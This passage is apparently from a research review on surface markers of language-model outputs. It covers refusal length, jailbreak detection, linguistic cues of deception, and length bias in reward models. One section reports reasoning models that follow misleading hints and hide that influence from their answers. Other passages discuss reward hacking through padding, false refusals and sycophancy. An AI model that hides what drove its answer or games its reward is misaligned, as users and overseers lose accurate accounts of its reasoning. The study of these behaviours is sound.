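| Mistral Large 123B | 23 | 49 | 3.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 12 | 5.76 |
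| Nemotron 12B VL | 27 | 37 | 8.25 |
| Nemotron 30B | 29 | 34 | 9.66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22 | 30 | 30.56 |

Suppose a program labels every response above a cutoff of 646 tokens, halfway between the pooled medians, as compliant. To label most refusals and most compliant responses correctly, a cutoff must be above the median length of the refusals and below that of the compliant responses. No cutoff can do this for Devstral 24B or LFM 1.2B, because their median refusal was longer than their median compliant response.

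The pooled cutoff can also fail on models whose compliant responses are longer than their refusals. Failure-First gives only ratios for individual models, so the following medians are invented. If GPT-OSS 120B's median refusal had 20 tokens, its median compliant response would have 611, and the program would misclassify most of its compliant responses as refusals. If DeepSeek R1's median refusal had 1,000 tokens, its median compliant response would have 1,150, and most of its refusals would be misclassified as compliance. A separate cutoff for each model could fix the problem for GPT-OSS 120B, but would help less with DeepSeek R1, whose medians are close together.

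Failure-First suggests that the ratio depends on whether a model refuses in one line or explains itself. This is plausible, since GPT-4o usually refused without giving a reason in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, while most newer models gave one. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals also included substantial alternative help, such as safety information. If refusals keep getting longer, length will become less useful for recognizing them.

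The ratios for individual models are uncertain, though. Devstral's comes from only 30 responses, and neither of the two reversed ratios is statistically significant. LFM's compliant responses had a lower median length but a higher mean, probably because a few were very long. Seven models showed a clear difference after a correction for testing 12 models, and in all seven the compliant responses were longer. The evidence that the gap varies in size is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses.

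The ratio also seems to depend on more than the model, since Llama 70B's was 1.08 on a free service and 3.27 on a paid one. The mix of prompts might explain some of this, because the analysis didn't compare responses to the same prompt, and some prompts call for much longer answers than others.

The labels are another weakness. Failure-First argues that systematic labeling errors would affect all models equally, but they might not. A judge that mistook long, explanatory refusals for compliance would make more errors on models that write such refusals. The analysis also left out partial answers, which are probably the hardest to classify by length.

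### Instructional phrases as a sign of unsafe answers

If refusals have recognizable wording, unsafe answers might too. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (April 2026), Luo and Gowda trained a classifier to recognize unsafe outputs from their words. It had a moderate AUROC of 0.70 on the small model DistilGPT2 and 0.67 on a version of Google's Gemma.

The researchers then examined the 50 features that counted most toward an "unsafe" label. None was an explicitly harmful term, and 32% were instructional phrases such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". Words such as "unfortunately", "therefore" and "references" counted toward a "safe" label. Luo and Gowda conclude that the classifier mostly recognizes style rather than harm.

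This led to both false positives and false negatives. The classifier flagged one clear refusal that went on to offer a list of resources, introduced by "here are". It could also miss harmful answers written as stories or descriptions. Only three of DistilGPT2's 16 unsafe outputs and one of Gemma's four contained any of four common instructional phrases.

The exact scores are unreliable because they are based on so few unsafe outputs from small models. Simple rules assigned the labels, and one rule looked for harmful or instruction-like content, so the classifier may have learned instructional phrases partly because that rule favored them. Even with perfect labels, a recipe and a dangerous set of instructions could share most of these phrases.

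### Whether the length of a request predicts refusal

Models might also be more likely to refuse a request when its text is long or has complicated sentences. Im and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by asking nine models to rewrite hate speech without the toxic language. The task is legitimate, so a refusal is a false refusal. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the English texts, depending on the model and dataset.

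The researchers compared the refused texts with the full dataset by length and by parse-tree depth, a measure of how deeply phrases are nested. In the main results, which cover four models on one dataset, the distributions largely overlapped. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen tended to refuse slightly shorter texts, while Mixtral tended to refuse slightly longer ones. The overlap doesn't rule out a small effect, but it suggests that neither feature would predict refusals well.

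Content mattered more. Models generally refused the more toxic texts, and some subjects were especially likely to trigger a refusal. Averaged over the models and English datasets, the share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as large among false refusals as in the original data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex.

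## Style as a sign of deception

Unlike a refusal, which has to be recognizable, a lie works only if the reader believes it. Any style that reveals a lie is therefore one the liar failed to avoid. Psychologists have looked for such signs in human lies for decades, and most ideas about how a deceptive model might write come from their research.

### What theories of human lying predict

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) summarizes the theories behind these markers. One is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent. If so, lies should be shorter and simpler than truthful accounts. They should also contain fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "except", and more verbs of simple motion, such as "walk" and "go".

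Another theory is that liars distance themselves from what they say to avoid blame or discomfort, so they should use fewer first-person pronouns ("I", "my"), more third-person ones ("they") and more hedges. According to reality monitoring theory, people remember real events with sights, sounds, places and times attached, so invented accounts should contain fewer of these details. Liars may also leave out names and times on purpose, because someone could check them.

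Velutharambath and colleagues adapted the full list of cues from earlier research. It includes fewer verbs overall, more hedges ("possibly"), and more boosters ("definitely"). The hedges and boosters would cancel out in a combined score.

Predictions about length conflict as well. In *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025) cite research on a "Pinocchio effect", in which lies contain more words than truths. They also note that liars from individualistic cultures often say "I" less, while liars from collectivistic cultures may say it more.

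### How the predictions hold up for people

Real lies don't follow these predictions closely. *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, a study of Donald Trump's tweets, found that the factually incorrect ones used fewer long words than the correct ones, as the mental-effort theory predicts. But they were also longer and more complex, and they contained more tentative words and more words expressing certainty. An incorrect tweet isn't necessarily a lie, so some of these differences may come from the subjects Trump tended to get wrong.

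The prediction about details has also failed at least once. In *Truth or lie*, false statements were more concrete than true ones. Lying also affected vocabulary more than sentence structure.

Many lies are embedded in mostly truthful accounts, and *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) studied accounts of this kind. Deceptive accounts averaged 145 words and truthful ones 132, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. (One of the paper's tables marks the truthful accounts as longer, but this contradicts both the averages and the discussion.) If the lengths in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, word count would separate the two kinds of account with an AUROC of about 0.56. Length would then be as weak a sign of deception as hedging was of error in the study by Sadi and colleagues. The best classifier that Loconte and Kleinberg tested was 64% accurate.

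### Arguments that the writer doesn't believe

Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that many earlier successes in detecting lies came from the way researchers had collected the texts. They therefore built three collections, called DeFaBel, in which a text counts as deceptive if it contradicts its author's beliefs, whether or not it is true. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat but argues that it is round would be deceptive under this definition. Ren and colleagues' test of lying by models, described earlier, also defines a lie by belief.

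For the first collection, German speakers wrote arguments for statements such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion" and then reported whether they believed the statements. One weakness of this design is that writing an argument can change the writer's mind. Another is that many participants probably had no firm opinion on topics such as watermelon seeds.

The second German collection and the English one fixed both problems. Each participant chose the statement they believed most strongly from a set of ten, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. After removing invalid responses, they had 968 German texts and 804 English ones, half of them deceptive.

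The researchers then measured features including word count, pronouns, variety of vocabulary and how often each part of speech appeared. None correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections, so neither a shorter text nor fewer verbs indicated that a writer didn't believe the argument.

This test could have missed a weak link, because the researchers corrected for the number of features they tried. With 804 texts and 100 features, for example, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.12 to be significant. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57, so a feature that just missed the cutoff would have been little use for judging a single text. Comparing the two arguments by each participant would be more sensitive, because it would remove differences between writers.

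For comparison, the researchers applied the same analysis to four earlier English collections. All had some significant correlations, but the strongest was only about 0.3. One collection, a set of short sentences on any topic, had correlations about as weak as those in DeFaBel, but some still reached significance, probably because the set has 7,168 texts.

The useful features also differed between collections. In a set of opinions on subjects such as abortion, truthful texts were longer and referred to their authors more often, as the theories predict. A second set of opinions showed similar trends. But a standard score for how "authentic" a text sounds was higher for truthful texts in the two sets of opinions and for deceptive texts in the other two collections.

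Deceptive texts had a more varied vocabulary in three of the four cases, the opposite of the prediction. Length may explain this in the opinion texts, since shorter texts repeat fewer words.

Classifiers and language models did no better on DeFaBel, where they consistently performed near chance, though some had done well on the earlier collections. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes largely reflect quirks of particular datasets. Their results apply best to calm, written persuasion. Nobody in these studies risked prison or losing a job, so the results can't rule out stronger signs of deception in a courtroom or a fraud investigation.

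The evidence from other human texts is similar. Papantoniou and colleagues tested ten collections in several languages. In eight of them, no feature differed even moderately between truthful and deceptive texts. The exceptions were one collection of hotel reviews and one of restaurant reviews.

*Domain-independent deception* (Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. It reports linguistic cues common to phishing, fake news, job scams and other deceptive texts, and significant transfer from one kind of deception to another. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a sign of deception. A phishing email has to get its reader to do something, such as enter a password, and a classifier could learn to recognize that kind of request. In DeFaBel, truthful and deceptive writers had the same task, so a classifier couldn't use a difference in purpose. Cues from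 scams may therefore help catch other scams but not a false answer to an ordinary question.

### Why the theories may not apply to models

According to *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, deceptive accounts should differ from truthful ones because lying puts people in a particular psychological and emotional state. Models have no evident guilt or fear, so they have no clear reason to distance themselves from a false claim by avoiding "I", and many of their factual answers contain no "I" anyway.

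The argument from mental effort is also weaker for language models. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the sentence is true or false. A reasoning model can work out a false story in its trace and then write a fluent answer, so any difficulty might never show in the text the user reads.

Reality monitoring assumes that honest people describe what they remember, while liars have to invent details. A model has no memory of staying in a hotel, so it can supply the color of the curtains as easily for an invented hotel as for a real one.

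Models could still imitate human patterns when they lie, because they learn from human writing, which includes both lies and descriptions of how liars talk. A model playing a nervous suspect may therefore hedge and stammer. But when the same model gives a user a false answer, it may sound the same as when it gives a true one, because developers train it to answer most questions in a similar tone.

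### Deceptive text written on request

Much of the research on deceptive text by models uses text that someone asked a model to write. The requester knows the text is deceptive, unlike a user whom a model misleads.

In *Master of Deceit*, Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produce texts similar to those in two collections of human truths and lies, one of online reviews and the other of transcribed interviews. The models' deceptive texts were wordier and more formal than the human lies and used more sophisticated vocabulary. The human lies contained more social references and conversational language.

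This finding compares deceptive models with deceptive people, so it doesn't show that a wordy, formal answer from a model is likely to be a lie. Models tend to write formally even when they are honest. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025) found that human text generally has simpler sentence structure than model text, and GPT-4o's frequent use of nominalizations, described earlier, fits the same pattern. For the interviews, part of the gap may also come from the difference between speech and writing. The relevant comparison for a user is between a model's lies and its truthful answers.

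An older study, *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023), shows how easily the two comparisons can get mixed up. It used 400 truthful hotel reviews by people, 400 fake ones by people and 400 by ChatGPT. It treated all of ChatGPT's reviews as deceptive, since a chatbot can't sleep in a hotel. It estimated 13 traits of each author, such as age, extraversion and empathy, from the wording of the reviews. A classifier based on these traits separated truthful from deceptive reviews with an AUROC of up to 0.966.

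That score mostly reflects who wrote the reviews. Truthful and fake human reviews differed significantly in only one trait, empathy, while ChatGPT's reviews differed from both and varied less among themselves. Because the collection contains no truthful text by ChatGPT, a classifier could score well by recognizing ChatGPT's writing without learning anything about how it deceives. Review length doesn't help either, since the prompt asked for 120 words and ChatGPT wrote 137 on average.

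Papantoniou and colleagues compared truthful and deceptive reviews and opinion pieces that Google's Gemma 2 wrote from scratch in five languages. They also had the model paraphrase human texts without changing whether each one was truthful or deceptive. They describe the deceptive texts as simpler and less specific, with shorter words and sentences and more vague words, hedges and adverbs. Gemma also used the present tense more in deceptive texts and the past tense more in truthful ones, which fits a theory that people describe invented events as if they were happening now.

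The differences were larger than in human lies, but the prompt probably caused many of them, because it instructed Gemma to apply "the appropriate linguistic markers" for truthful or deceptive text. The experiment therefore shows how Gemma imitates a lie, which may be quite different from how it writes when it misleads someone. The prompt for new texts also set a length of about 160 words, so those texts can't show whether lies are naturally shorter.

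Even with this instruction, few markers were consistent. The researchers analyzed 22 sets of texts, ten of paraphrases and twelve of new writing. The use of hedges differed at least moderately in only three sets, and in one of those the truthful texts had more. Verb frequency differed in only one set, where the deceptive versions contained more verbs, although the theories predict fewer. Sentence length was somewhat more consistent. The truthful versions had longer sentences in five sets of paraphrases.

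Detectors trained on human lies also did poorly on Gemma's fake reviews. Papantoniou and colleagues trained several detectors on a mixture of ten English deception datasets and tested them on the texts that Gemma had written from scratch. On the reviews, their accuracy was mostly close to the baseline or below it.

### Answers that leave out an influence

A model can also mislead its user by hiding why it gave an answer. Young (March 2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested this with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a claim that someone had gained unauthorized access to the answer key. Young kept the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and searched the trace and the final answer for keywords related to the hint:

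| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and it also depended on the hint. Models often mentioned following a professor's hint, but were much less likely to mention an earlier answer or a stolen answer key.

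Trace length was almost no help in finding these omissions. The median trace had 4,276 tokens when the answer left out the hint and 4,832 when it mentioned it. The rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when neither group tends to have longer traces and 1 when every trace in one group is longer, was 0.064, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.53. Even that small difference may come from the mix of models, because Young found no significant difference between traces from the same model. Some of the longest outputs also hit a token limit before finishing the answer, which could have affected the comparison.

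Young's analysis can't show whether a very short answer is a warning sign, because it covers only answers that followed the hint. Many of the answers that omitted the hint consisted of a single letter, which leaves no room for an explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers and often gave only a letter. But a single letter is also a normal reply to a multiple-choice question, so using it as a warning would require knowing how often the same model replies with a letter when no hint has influenced it.

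Other answers included a full explanation that gave no sign of the hint's influence. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's trace supported option B, but the model chose option D, as the hint suggested. It then explained that diabetes dilutes the urine and so reduces mineral deposits on catheters, an argument that appeared nowhere in the trace. The explanation is specific, unhedged and written like a textbook, so a reader looking for vague language or missing details would find nothing suspicious.

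The traces were sometimes more revealing. Step-3.5-Flash worked out that the correct answer to an anatomy question was A, noted that the answer key listed C, and wrote "I'll go with C". GPT-OSS-120B's trace included a plan to leave a point out of its answer to avoid confusion. Young found such passages by reading more than 60 selected cases, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The passages are revealing because of their content, which a count of hedges or verbs would probably miss.

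The 55.4% also relies on surface markers, in this case word lists, which have the problems described earlier. The list for one kind of hint includes "source", so a trace about a light source would count as mentioning the hint. A trace of several thousand tokens is much more likely to contain such a word than a one-letter answer. Length could therefore explain some of the gap between traces and answers, although the cases Young read show that at least part of it is real.

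It is less clear whether these omissions are deception. A model that concludes that A is correct and answers C has given an answer it had reason to treat as false. But it may have taken the hint as an instruction about which answer the user wanted. Young suggests that the omissions come mainly from training, because rewarding correct answers gives a model no reason to mention what influenced it. If so, they might look different from lies told to achieve a goal.

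### Lies that the model chooses to tell

In the RogueAI game described earlier, style helped identify the deceptive agent. But that agent was assigned to deceive, so the result may not apply to a model that misleads its user without being told to.

A test of such lies would also have to control for topic, because the word-based classifier of harmful answers described earlier mostly detected topics.

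A direct test could start from Ren and colleagues' neutral and pressured questions. Comparing a model's lies with its neutral answers would not be enough, because adding the incentive changes the prompt, which can itself change the style. A model asked to write as a company's spokesperson, for example, will produce something that sounds like a press release whether or not it is true.

As with errors, it is better to compare repeated replies to the same prompt, here honest and dishonest replies given under the same pressure.

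For a person who can question the model directly, repeating the question in new conversations without the incentive to lie is a better test than judging style. If the new answers consistently contradict the original, that is stronger evidence of a lie than any of the markers in this section, although this test can't reveal a lie that the model repeats every time.

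## What happens to length when it is rewarded

Most of the evidence so far comes from outputs that researchers observed without trying to change them. Once a developer selects or trains for a marker, its link with quality can weaken or disappear. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Length is the best-documented case in language models, partly because preference training made answers longer before anyone was trying to.

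### Why optimization can break a correlation

Suppose the length and quality of a model's answers to a question follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. If someone samples 16 answers and keeps the longest, its length will be, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Expected quality rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of length, so the chosen answer will be about 0.88 standard deviations better than average. Picking the best answer directly would gain 1.77 standard deviations of quality, so picking the longest captures about half of the possible gain.

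Selection works here because length and quality go together in the answers the model already writes, but training can change that relationship. A model that earns more reward for longer answers can add relevant detail, but it can also repeat itself or restate the question. Padding could raise length by the same 1.77 standard deviations with no gain in quality. We can't predict whether the model will add detail or padding from the original correlation of 0.5, because it describes only the answers from before training.

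Optimization can shift a marker's level, remove its variation, or break its link with quality. If every answer becomes 100 words longer and the longer ones are still better, only the level has shifted. Length still ranks answers correctly, but any cutoff chosen before training is now wrong. Measuring again on new outputs corrects the cutoff.

If training pushes every answer to about 250 words, length no longer varies and can't separate good answers from bad ones. Picking the longest answer from each set of 16 has a milder version of this effect, even though the model hasn't changed. The chosen answers vary only about half as much in length as ordinary answers, and among them the correlation between length and quality falls from 0.5 to about 0.3.

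A lost correlation between length and quality is the hardest change to notice. Answers may still vary in length, and the average may look normal, but the longer ones have stopped being better. Detecting this requires judging the quality of the new outputs.

### How a reward model learns to prefer length

Preference data records which of two answers someone chose, not how good each one was. To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

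P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The predicted probability that one response is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't include why someone preferred an answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines WebGPT, a set of human judgments on long answers to open-ended questions. People preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. A reward model given only which answer was longer would fit these choices best by scoring the longer one 0.23 points higher (the natural logarithm of 0.557/0.443). That difference is small, but a language model in training can gain it on every answer by writing a longer one.

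The language model then learns to maximize

reward − β × drift

where drift (formally, the KL divergence) measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

### The 2023 experiments

Singhal and colleagues ran this procedure on small Llama models with three sets of preference data. Besides WebGPT, they used Stack, which has technical questions with upvotes as the judgments, and RLCD, which has conversations in which a model wrote better and worse replies on instruction. To compare the results, a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models chose between each trained model's answers and the starting model's answers:

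| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins after training on the ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins for the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

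To calculate the third row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

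The exact figure of 2% is unreliable because the WebGPT answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A second run with a larger β kept the average length at 120 tokens, which allowed a better comparison. In that run, 15% of the gain was not explained by length, so length still accounted for most of it. Stack may differ because its answers were already close to the length limit.

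Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone by replacing the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals the target length L. On all three datasets, this formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

Even if the simulated annotators favor long answers, that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift term penalized repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write, and so pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. When they removed the drift term, answers grew to 167 tokens and wins fell to 53%. Rewarding length therefore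 doesn't always produce padding, and limits on how far the model can change affect the result.

### Remedies that mostly failed

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the training procedure: subtracting a length penalty, ignoring very long outputs, increasing β and rescaling the rewards. These usually made answers shorter than ordinary training did, but never as short as the starting model's. In the simulated comparisons, every model trained with one of these changes won less than half the time against the ordinarily trained model. The length penalty and ignoring very long outputs each made training fail on two of the three datasets, where the reward never rose.

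Another experiment balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Balancing did work on Stack. The reward model became less accurate, but the outputs of the language model trained with it averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 at the start, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers may have other features that a reward model can easily learn.

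To find out why balancing failed elsewhere, they tracked the reward models' predictions on each training pair. For most pairs, the predicted difference in reward between the two answers stayed near zero. The confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including when people had preferred the shorter one. The reward models had apparently learned little besides length, because length was easy to learn.

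### Newer reward models can penalize correct answers for being wordy

Developers have since curated preference data to remove the bias toward length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a concise correct one, averaging 171, from the same language model. They then had that model rewrite the correct answer to be much wordier, averaging 477 words.

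Each reward model scored the correct answer against the wrong one, once in its concise form and once in its wordy form. Ideally, the wordy form should win just as often. These are the percentages of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, before and after a correction explained below:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Wordy, before | Concise, after | Wordy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
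| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa shows the well-known bias toward longer answers. It couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they were similar in length, but it seemed 83.7% accurate when the correct answer was also the longest. The four newer models have the opposite bias, toward shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct answer was wordy, which left it only slightly better than chance. A language model trained on its scores could learn that a short wrong answer is nearly as good as a long correct one.

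Some of the drop may be deserved if the rewriting introduced mistakes. But the correction restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models, which suggests that wordiness itself caused much of the drop.

### Removing a direction from the activations

The correction by Fein and colleagues changes the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers it computes before producing a score. They averaged the activations for wordy correct answers, did the same for concise correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents wordiness. For a new answer with activations h, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

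h′ = h − (p · h)p

For example, if the activations were the pair (3, 4) and the direction were (1, 0), the corrected activations would be (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from the corrected activations. The method requires no retraining and works whether the reward model favors long answers or penalizes them.

The correction did little harm on other tests. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a more practical test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem. The average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The newer models' results barely changed, so their length bias may matter less when the candidates vary in length only as much as ordinary answers do.

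Whether a reward model favors long answers also depends on the test. The same four newer models that penalized wordy mathematics gave higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations don't prove bias, because the test pools many prompts, some of which call for longer answers, and good answers may be longer on average.

Pooling answers to different prompts can also make a bad correction look good. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward changes with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts that trend. On answers to general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But when Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt after the correction, all four newer models favored shorter ones. In the mathematics test, the correction reduced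 the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's chosen answers from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models also favor features of style other than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers into pairs in which one version had much more of the feature but was otherwise as similar as possible to the other. They then compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

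The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. The strong preference for lists isn't necessarily a mistake, because people liked lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the choices differed more than half the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

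The training data explains part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned a slight preference for jargon into a strong one. People may also have chosen answers with jargon for other reasons, such as accuracy, that happened to go with technical language.

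Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra pairs of answers in which the worse one had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had already matched human preferences and retraining made them favor lists less than people do. Disagreement also rose slightly for sycophancy, where there had been little bias to correct.

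### A correction that follows the curve

Many corrections for length bias assume that each extra word adds the same amount of reward. In the reward models that Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), however, reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off, sometimes falling slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep lowering the scores of long answers after extra length had stopped raising them.

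One method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone. It also trains the reward model to match human choices while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the small network's predictions. Training switches between the two models every eight steps so that the small network can track the bias as it changes.

To check the result, Zhao and colleagues split the test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80.7% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 56.9% of those where they preferred the shorter one. After the correction, these figures were 73.6% and 65.7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. With Gemma 2 9B, the correction shrank the accuracy gap between the two groups from 33 points to less than three.

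The overall score would have hidden this improvement, because the longer answer was the better one in 58% of the test pairs, and a reward model can gain accuracy on such a test just by favoring length. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is better is easy and needs no new data.

### Whether people are right to prefer detail

A common reply is that longer answers often deserve their higher scores. Zhao and colleagues note that people tend to rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate when longer answers contain more information.

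This reply weakens some of the evidence. Comparing answers within a length band removes the value of added information as well as the padding. The 2% on WebGPT therefore shows how the reward rose, but not that the longer answers were no better. If readers do prefer detail, it is also reasonable for a reward model's accuracy to differ somewhat between Zhao and colleagues' two groups.

However, the reply doesn't justify a bonus for length itself. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the rewriting was meant to add words but not substance, and reward models often disagreed with people about the result. People can also be wrong to prefer more text. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues described at the start, longer explanations raised readers' confidence without any gain in accuracy.

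Fein and colleagues hold that wordiness alone should not change which of two answers wins when one is right and the other is wrong. This is a more sensible standard than complete indifference to length, and it is easy to test in mathematics. For an essay or medical advice, someone would have to judge whether each added sentence was useful to the reader, which is the kind of judgment that counting words was supposed to avoid.

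### What a length penalty can do to accuracy

The simplest way to shorten answers is to subtract something for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted zero, four or eight reward points per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting. The models also answered trivia questions and gave a probability that each answer was right:

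| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Trivia accuracy | Average stated confidence | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. But the models also became less accurate on trivia and stated more confidence, and their stated confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Tracking only length and multiple-choice scores would not have revealed these problems.

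Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Reward models also give higher scores to confident wording (the next section covers how they treat hedging), so a model can still raise its score by sounding confident when longer answers no longer help. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and the researchers didn't measure whether the penalized models declined to answer more often. The result also comes from one small language model and one reward model. At the highest penalty, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

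A length penalty may have other side effects. Miao and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that one led their models to give overly cautious refusals. A penalty might also favor flattery. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the trivia experiment.

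### Why the same correction can help or hurt

A simple model by Lamparth and colleagues explains why a test on existing answers can't show whether a correction will work. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and that these three features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers. Training then raises each feature in proportion to how strongly it varies with the total reward. Removing length from the reward changes the average quality after training by

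−(covariance of length and quality) / β

The covariance between length and quality is positive when longer answers tend to be better and negative when they tend to be worse. With β equal to 1 and a covariance of 0.5, removing length from the reward lowers quality by 0.5, because training no longer favors the longer, better answers. With a covariance of −0.5, the same change raises quality by 0.5. The two cases differ only in the starting model. The correction is the same in both, and so is its score on any fixed set of test answers.

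Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem affects every test that uses only a fixed set of answers, even when the quality of every answer is known perfectly. The solution is to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure the quality of the outputs and other features, such as confidence and sycophancy. They reviewed 30 published corrections, including the direction-removal method that some of them developed, and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another.

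### Length penalties in reasoning training

Penalizing length is also a natural remedy for reasoning models, because their traces are long and much of the text is unnecessary. A program checks the answer in this setting, so no reward model can introduce a stylistic preference. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, in which a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns nothing. It reports that this simple reward often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

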